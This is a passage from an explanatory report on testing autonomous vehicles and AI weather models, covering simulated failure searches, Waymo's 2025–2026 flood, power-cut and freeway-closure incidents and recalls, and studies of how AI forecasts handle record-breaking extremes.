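The assessment begins with something like a human driving test, covering 14 skills such as responding to a car that cuts in. Testers run cases for each skill that range from easy to very hard, leaving out any where no driver could avoid a collision. They run each case three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides even once. In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It responded correctly to traffic lights and to pedestrians on crosswalks, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79 per cent of runs.

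To make the simulated human drivers crash as real ones do, the researchers gave each a small chance of ignoring a neighbouring vehicle for a while. They adjusted these chances until the types of crash resembled those in real statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is less impressive because the researchers had tuned the simulation towards real crash data.

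Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Accelerated testing is convenient but not necessary for a car this unsafe, since ordinary simulated driving would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. It would matter much more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 10 million miles to crash 30 times.

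The test measured only how the software made decisions. To simplify the test, the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding vehicles instead of making it find them with cameras and lidar, so a sensing error like the Cruise robotaxi's could not have occurred in these runs.

### What "unknown" failures are

Liu and colleagues argue that the accelerated test can reveal "unknown unsafe" events, the kind that ISO 21448 asks developers to look for. Their results include three examples, which support the claim to different degrees:

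- On a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers who were about to enter its path without the right of way. It reacted only once they were in front of it, which led to several crashes.
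- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Its prediction program did not take traffic lights into account. Autoware's manual already listed this as a known limitation.

The roundabout fault is a real discovery, but the traffic-light fault was unknown only to the testers, who deliberately worked without information about the software. The ACAS X search also found a known fault. In some encounters between three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got instructions to hold the same vertical speed while they flew towards each other. When the researchers reported this, the developers said they already knew about the problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. Rediscovering a known fault is still useful evidence that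 a search works.

All of these failures are combinations of things the simulator could already represent. In one demonstration by Feng and colleagues, the adversary controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and chose one of 33 actions for each every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion possible combinations at each step. In one crash the program found, three cars boxed in the tested car from different sides, though nobody had written such a scenario.

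But all 33 actions are accelerations or lane changes, so no sequence of them can put a patch of ice or a mattress on the road. Feng and colleagues state that their test mainly covers moving objects and the shape of the road, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scenario. Weather, for example, belongs to another layer. Omitting an event sets both p and q to zero for it, so the weights cannot correct for the omission.

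The people who set up a search can also choose to exclude situations. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, used more than 32,000 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system. Programs generated the roads for a competition whose rules required each test to use one continuous road that did not cross itself. The tests therefore include no intersections or roundabouts.

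Another, less obvious limit of the Michigan method is that it estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car, whose software it treats as a black box. It then mixes the dangerous manoeuvres with natural driving, so that nothing possible in natural traffic has a probability of zero. But if a harmless-looking manoeuvre confuses only the automated car, the search will not make it more common, and the test will find the fault little faster than ordinary simulated driving would.

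### From the simulator to the test track

A failure found in a simulator may not happen on a real vehicle, whose brakes, steering and computers respond differently from the simulated ones. Researchers can measure this directly by physically recreating a random sample of the simulated failures and counting how many recur. None of the aircraft or driving studies above reports such a count.

The nearest evidence comes from Mcity, where Liu and colleagues drove a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware among virtual cars, on the same route as in the simulation. They report that several laps produced a variety of crashes "consistent with the simulation testing results". In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The paper does not give the number of laps or crashes, so readers cannot calculate a recurrence rate from it.

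These laps tested whether Autoware's decisions still led to crashes when a real car carried them out. They did not test its perception, because the researchers again gave it the true positions of the other vehicles. They also did not test the model of human drivers, because the car was surrounded by the same kind of virtual traffic as in the simulation. The agreement between the laps and the simulation shows that errors in simulating the car itself were not the main cause of the crashes.

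The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3, using its own cameras and version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car across its path in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. Autoware had failed both kinds of test in simulation, but the two cars run different software, so the difference can't be used to judge the simulator's accuracy. With only ten cases, the Tesla's failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the cases were a random sample.

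The ACAS X simulator ran the FAA's compiled prototype itself, not a model of it, so the advice in each near collision was what that program would give for the same inputs. Whether the results transfer to real flights remains uncertain because real sensors might not supply those inputs and pilots might not fly that way. Noise-free sensors and perfectly obedient pilots make the simulated encounters easier than some real ones, while the lack of traffic warnings makes them harder.

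For cars, even a small test-track experiment would be informative. If 15 of 20 randomly chosen simulated failures recurred on the track, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recurrence rate would be about 51 to 91 per cent. The team should also recreate a sample of cases that the car passed in simulation. Any failures among these would reveal dangers that the simulator missed, which the recurrence rate does not measure.

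## Waymo's simulated rare events and its road incidents, 2025 to 2026

The Michigan search program could only change how other cars moved. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator with a far wider scope. An engineer types a description, and the simulator generates what a car's sensors might record in snow, a fire or a flood.

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's real cars had incidents during a power cut, in floodwater and at closed freeway lanes. Public records describe these incidents in some detail but do not show which situations Waymo had simulated beforehand.

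### The Waymo World Model

Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from data from a company's own cars. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. After further training, the model could also produce lidar data to go with the camera images.

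Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- Driving actions change what the Waymo car does. Engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and see what might have happened if it had gone ahead.
- The scene layout sets the shape of the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene.

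Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar data. Waymo considers this its most realistic use, because the scene comes from real footage.

Older methods reconstruct a scene from recordings. Their images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The world model, which allows control over the car's driving actions, generates a plausible view instead, though it may differ from what was really there.

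Waymo argues that rare events are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", and that simulating them prepares its software before it encounters them on the road. This is a good argument for using the model to find faults, because a generated elephant can reveal that the software has no sensible response to a large animal even if some of its details are wrong.

Estimating how safely a car would handle the event requires much more accuracy, and Waymo's announcement contains no accuracy figures. It does not compare generated lidar data with real recordings, or the software's decisions in a generated scene with its decisions in the corresponding real scene. Robotics researchers have published comparisons of this kind for their own world models.

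A simulated flood can look realistic in images and still be a poor test if its lidar data are wrong. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so a real lidar may record a gap where the road should be. If the model generated the same lidar data for a flood as for a wet road, the test could give the car different sensor data from what it would receive in a real flood.

### The San Francisco power cut

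On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

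The San Francisco Chronicle reported 1,600 stalled cars, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

A short calculation shows how cars that handle most signals correctly can still bring a fleet to a halt. Suppose that N cars each drive for a time T between requests and then wait for a time W. Together they make N/(T + W) requests an hour. If the staff can answer at most X requests an hour, then N/(T + W) cannot exceed X for long, so

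W ≥ N/X − T.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, staff can answer 720 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every two hours, and the staff can easily handle the resulting 500 requests an hour. During a power cut, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. The staff can then answer each car only once every 83 minutes on average, so the average wait rises to at least 83 − 20 = 63 minutes, and about 760 cars are standing still at any moment.

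The queue starts to build when N exceeds XT, which is 240 cars in this example. A fleet of 200 would get through the same power cut with short waits. Waits grow sharply once the fleet passes this threshold, much as the Millennium Bridge's sway did once the number of walkers passed a critical value. This would explain why Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its service was new and has said that it is adapting them to its present size. Its main technical fix gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. The cars would then make fewer requests, which means a larger T in the formula.

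Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were also blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. He also speculates that a poor method of sorting requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

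Smith called the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable". In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for plans that account for remote staff being overwhelmed.

To find the problem in simulation, engineers would have had to include the number of cars, the number of staff and the rate of requests. A simple program can do this without generating images. A simulation of one car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem, however realistic its images.

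### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

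Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall filing describes the defect as the vehicle slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road.

The restrictions were an interim remedy. The software could still make the same mistake, so safety depended on keeping the cars away from floods. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the final remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

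On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, and its interim remedy relied on them, but the car reached the water before the service had issued any flash-flood alert.

San Antonio's service had been suspended since late April, and Waymo now also stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Smith told Transport Topics that pausing was responsible in the short term but that a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need more simulations and more real data, which would probably require a lot of driving, some of it supervised by people.

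Waymo's cars could also be too cautious. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May, one stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, forcing other drivers into deeper water. One passenger's car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended the service for the rest of the day, but stopped cars were already clogging the streets.

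The two errors pull in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, D the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping when the road is passable. Stopping is the better choice when

p > S/(S + D).

If D is 99 times S, a car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 1 per cent. But S depends on what the other cars are doing. One needless stop causes a short delay, but if dozens of cars stop in the same storm, they can block the remaining routes, including those ambulances need. A threshold that is right for one car may be too cautious for a fleet.

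Waymo appears not to have published a final remedy for the April recall by the end of November. It is unclear whether any change since April made the cars more hesitant.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings, describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from later recall documents.

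| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
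| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and starts returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars have eight further incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Cars have three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed freeway lanes and another over manual traffic control |

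In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars described it as "freaking out" near a point where several lanes merged, which would fit the second explanation.

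The June update addressed both. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority than other hazards, and slowed a car that might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. By late July its cars were back on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

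The filings list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Rivers counts 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The update had therefore not removed the problem. Whether it reduced the risk can't be determined from these counts, because the filings give neither the freeway miles driven nor the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Highway 101 and an incident on Highway 280, where a video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and planned to continue testing with a specialist in the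 car. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

The late-November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

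Waymo had had similar problems with an earlier fix. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed. Most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was in place.

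This pattern resembles the "pesticide paradox", in which repairs fit only the existing tests. A good test therefore uses closures or school buses that the engineers did not study while making the repair. Waymo's filings do not describe how the company tested its updates, so the paradox is only one possible explanation.

### What kind of failure each incident was

An incident can happen because the tests did not include the situation, because the software responded wrongly to a known hazard, or because many cars interacted. The table gives the most likely explanation for each incident.

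| Incident | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2025 | Interaction across the fleet | Cars crossed thousands of dark signals, but their requests together overwhelmed the staff |
| San Antonio flood, April | Wrong response to a known hazard | The car detected the water and drove on |
| Atlanta flood, May | Wrong response to a known hazard | Waymo had already recalled the software for this, and its interim limits did not keep the car away |
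| Freeway closures, April and May | Wrong response to a known hazard | Cars missed signs, or gave other hazards priority over cones |
| Freeway closures, October and November | Wrong response to a known hazard | The June update was meant to prevent similar incidents |
| Collision after a police officer's directions | Possibly a situation absent from the tests | The officer disappeared from view at a critical moment |
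| San Francisco floods, November | Wrong response, made worse by interaction across the fleet | Cars stopped at water and blocked the remaining lanes |

The collision involving the police officer is the incident most likely to reflect a missing test, because it depended on an unusual coincidence, but Waymo may have tested hidden officers and missed only this version. The other classifications are consistent with either thorough or poor testing. For example, Waymo may have simulated a flooded fast road many times without finding the fault, or may never have simulated one.

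Floods, road works, dark traffic lights and school buses would appear on almost any list of driving hazards, so the incidents are weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen the problems. They suggest more about how hard it is to get the right response every time and to check that a repair works.

The world model could help with some of this by letting engineers vary the position of cones and signs, or convert dashcam footage of real closures into tests. Since the Phoenix cars failed to recognise signs, such a test would be informative only if the software responded to generated signs as it does to real ones.

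A flood test also needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. For a car of 2,000 kilograms with a floor area of 8 square metres, that takes

2,000/(1,000 × 8) = 0.25 metres

of water above the floor, and a current can push it sideways earlier because its tyres grip less as it becomes lighter. A world model does not calculate buoyancy, so it might generate a video in which the car slows down, crosses deep water and carries on. An engineer who counted only collisions would pass that run. One who counted any entry into water of unknown depth as a failure would catch the San Antonio fault without simulating buoyancy at all.

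### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
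| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85 per cent below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. The total mileage is close to the 273 million miles needed for a test based on deaths alone, but Waymo's category also includes serious injuries, so its crash count can't be used for that test.

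The injury benchmark adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent, so the conclusion would still hold.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage for crashes of all severities. It covered about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes,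 which is close to Waymo's own figure.

IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong.

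Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This could explain part of the difference in injuries, but much less of the 93 per cent reduction Waymo reports in crashes that injure pedestrians.

### A good average and repeated surprises

Most of the incidents barely affect these statistics, because Waymo's record measures injuries and damage and the incidents mostly involved danger and obstruction. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, the flooded cars in San Antonio and Atlanta were empty, and a car that waits at a junction for an hour adds nothing to the crash rate.

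The incidents were also rare compared with the distance driven. Waymo's cars drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, or about 19 million miles during the 38 days of the spring freeway incidents. The 13 incidents therefore amount to about 0.7 per million miles. If one in ten had injured someone, the injury rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.74 per million miles, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77.

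An average over all driving can therefore stay excellent while the cars handle one uncommon condition badly. The average is even less informative about freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. The IIHS study also contains no driverless freeway miles, although freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. California's regulator had to decide whether the cars were safe around construction workers on freeways, which these data do not cover. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by a single viral video. That is sound advice for judging whether the cars are safer overall on city streets.

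Identical software also makes failures cluster, because thousands of cars tend to respond to a closure, a storm or a power cut in the same way, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars blocks a lane for an hour once a year. If the stoppages are spread over the year, one happens about every nine hours on average, and traffic flows round it. If they all happen on the same evening, the yearly average is the same, but traffic across the city stops.

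Some surprises may also come from the heavy tail of rare hazards that Koopman describes, but that isn't needed to explain repeated failures at road works and school buses. Those failures should be measured as a rate for each condition. For freeway closures, Waymo could count how many its cars encounter and how many they enter. If the cars encountered about 3,000 varied closures without entering one, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000.

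## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Waymo's announcement of its world model gave no accuracy figures. Weather forecasters can test a learned simulator much more thoroughly, because they can compare each forecast with the actual weather a few days later. AI models trained on past weather now match or beat the best physics-based models on average accuracy. Researchers disagree about how well these models predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

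### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It starts from an estimate of the current weather and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how every value changes over a few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a box. The equations stay the same when a temperature passes the local record.

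An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, N, that takes much longer steps:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. The program feeds each result back into the network to reach later dates. Most such models learned from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models still rely on physics-based ones for training data, starting conditions and benchmarks.

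Longer time steps seem to make AI weather forecasts more accurate. In a physics-based model, tiny errors in small eddies grow quickly and spread to larger scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models avoid much of this growth because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The team found that forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather stayed useful for 9.3 days when run in 24-hour steps and 2.0 days when run in one-hour steps. Shorter steps also give the network's own errors more chances to build up, so this comparison alone does not separate the two causes. The team found the same pattern in a simple mathematical system where it could control what the training data left out.

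### Why a low average error flattens extremes

Many AI weather models learn by minimising the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the outcome Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a forecast of a has an expected squared error of

(a − μ)² + σ²,

which is smallest when a = μ. The network therefore learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a storm will drop 100 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 50 millimetres for both gives a total squared error of 50² + 50² = 5,000, whichever town gets the rain. A forecast that puts all 100 millimetres on one town has no error half the time and an error of 100² + 100² = 20,000 the other half, or 10,000 on average. Training therefore favours the first forecast, although it describes an event that cannot happen.

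The models also predict extremes less accurately because extremes are rare in the training data and because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Newer probabilistic models address the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each represent one possible outcome. In the example, half of the forecasts would put 100 millimetres on one town, and half would put it on the other.

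### Training without strong cyclones

A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that makes single forecasts. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were stronger than any tropical cyclone in the remaining training data.

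The team measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They prepared five training sets and trained five copies of the model on each, 25 in all.

| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
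|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Followed the strengthening fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25 per cent of the samples, none with a strong tropical cyclone | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25 per cent | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Such samples from that basin only | Storms there strengthened, and 3 of 13 forecasts matched the full model |
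| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that basin only | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph within 24 hours in 2023. For each training set, five copies of the model forecast the storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts. With the full and random sets, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all forecasts. With the set that lacked strong cyclones, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. Even when a forecast started from a storm with pressure already below 988 hPa, the model weakened it towards the range in its training data.

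The random set shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as the others, so the usual accuracy measures would not have revealed the problem.

The reduced training data still contained pressures below 970 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help, probably because those storms work differently from tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds near the centre, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air.

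Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure and the right side the outward forces that balance it. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both the full model and the one without strong cyclones broke this balance to a similar degree. A network can therefore predict a storm's pressure fairly well without obeying the balance, and forcing it to obey might not cure the failure on unseen storms.

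The experiment gives clear evidence about one model and one kind of event. It was a severe test, because the team removed all storms between 988 and 970 hPa from the training data, as well as the strongest storms. A real storm that broke the world record by one or two hectopascals would be much closer to the model's training examples.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

A model might predict an event that a place has never had in two ways. It could extrapolate a stronger event from weaker ones, or it could apply a pattern from comparable or stronger events elsewhere, which Sun's team calls translocation. In the cyclone experiment, the model trained without strong cyclones could not extrapolate, but the models trained without them in only one basin could apply some of what they had learned from other basins.

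*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the rainfall in Dubai on 16 April 2024. According to ERA5, a 100-kilometre square around the city received an average of 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, and ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. Another AI model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 millimetres five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead.

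The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast's forecast depended on them, the team trained it further on data altered so that such storms never dropped more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours outside the Dubai area, and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new version's rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Its global accuracy hardly changed.

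This is strong evidence that rainfall in other regions affected the Dubai forecast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data withheld heavy storms and also trained the model to predict little rain from storms with the same winds and moisture.

The team's other evidence against extrapolation is that GraphCast underestimated even extremes within its training range. In five storms that peaked at about 90 to 100 millimetres, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm that peaked at 126. Part of this shortfall comes from the smoothing of fine detail. FuXi's forecasts also suggest this, because the Dubai storm was equally rare in its training data whether the forecast was made one day or five days ahead.

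### Heat, cold and wind records

Case studies can mislead if researchers happen to choose unusual events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests forecasts of every local record in 2018 and 2020. It compares HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

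The team divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in a test year counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

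Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. In two-day forecasts of these events, the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the local maximum. HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

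### Why later tests favoured AI

Two teams challenged that conclusion in October 2026. One objection is statistical. Suppose that a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature will follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the record is 40°C. The forecaster announces the mean. Anyone who checks only the days when the record fell will find these average errors:

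| Days included in the check | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

The AI models in the earlier study forecast something close to the mean. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the best possible forecast of the mean falls short of record-breaking events, and that the shortfall grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record.

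In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) add that HRES is a single run, so averaging does not smooth out its extremes. On record days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases.

But these arguments do not fully explain why HRES did better. A run drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38°C on the record days, because the draw does not depend on whether a record is set. HRES must have had some other advantage, much of which came from the choice of reference data. Zhang's team mostly judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the state from which HRES forecasts start. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, all three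 AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, but HRES beat them when judged against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records with either reference.

The two reference datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

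Both October teams then compared AI ensembles with physics-based ones. Wessel's team tested two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat records in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so most of those misses came from correctable errors. The AI systems still had better overall scores.

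These figures treat the operational analysis as the truth. The AI ensembles had a smaller advantage when the forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. At these stations, 50 to 52 per cent of heat records were hotter than any member of an AI ensemble predicted, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven's team tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. For wind, three beat it by 16 to 19 per cent, but the smallest model was 29 per cent worse.

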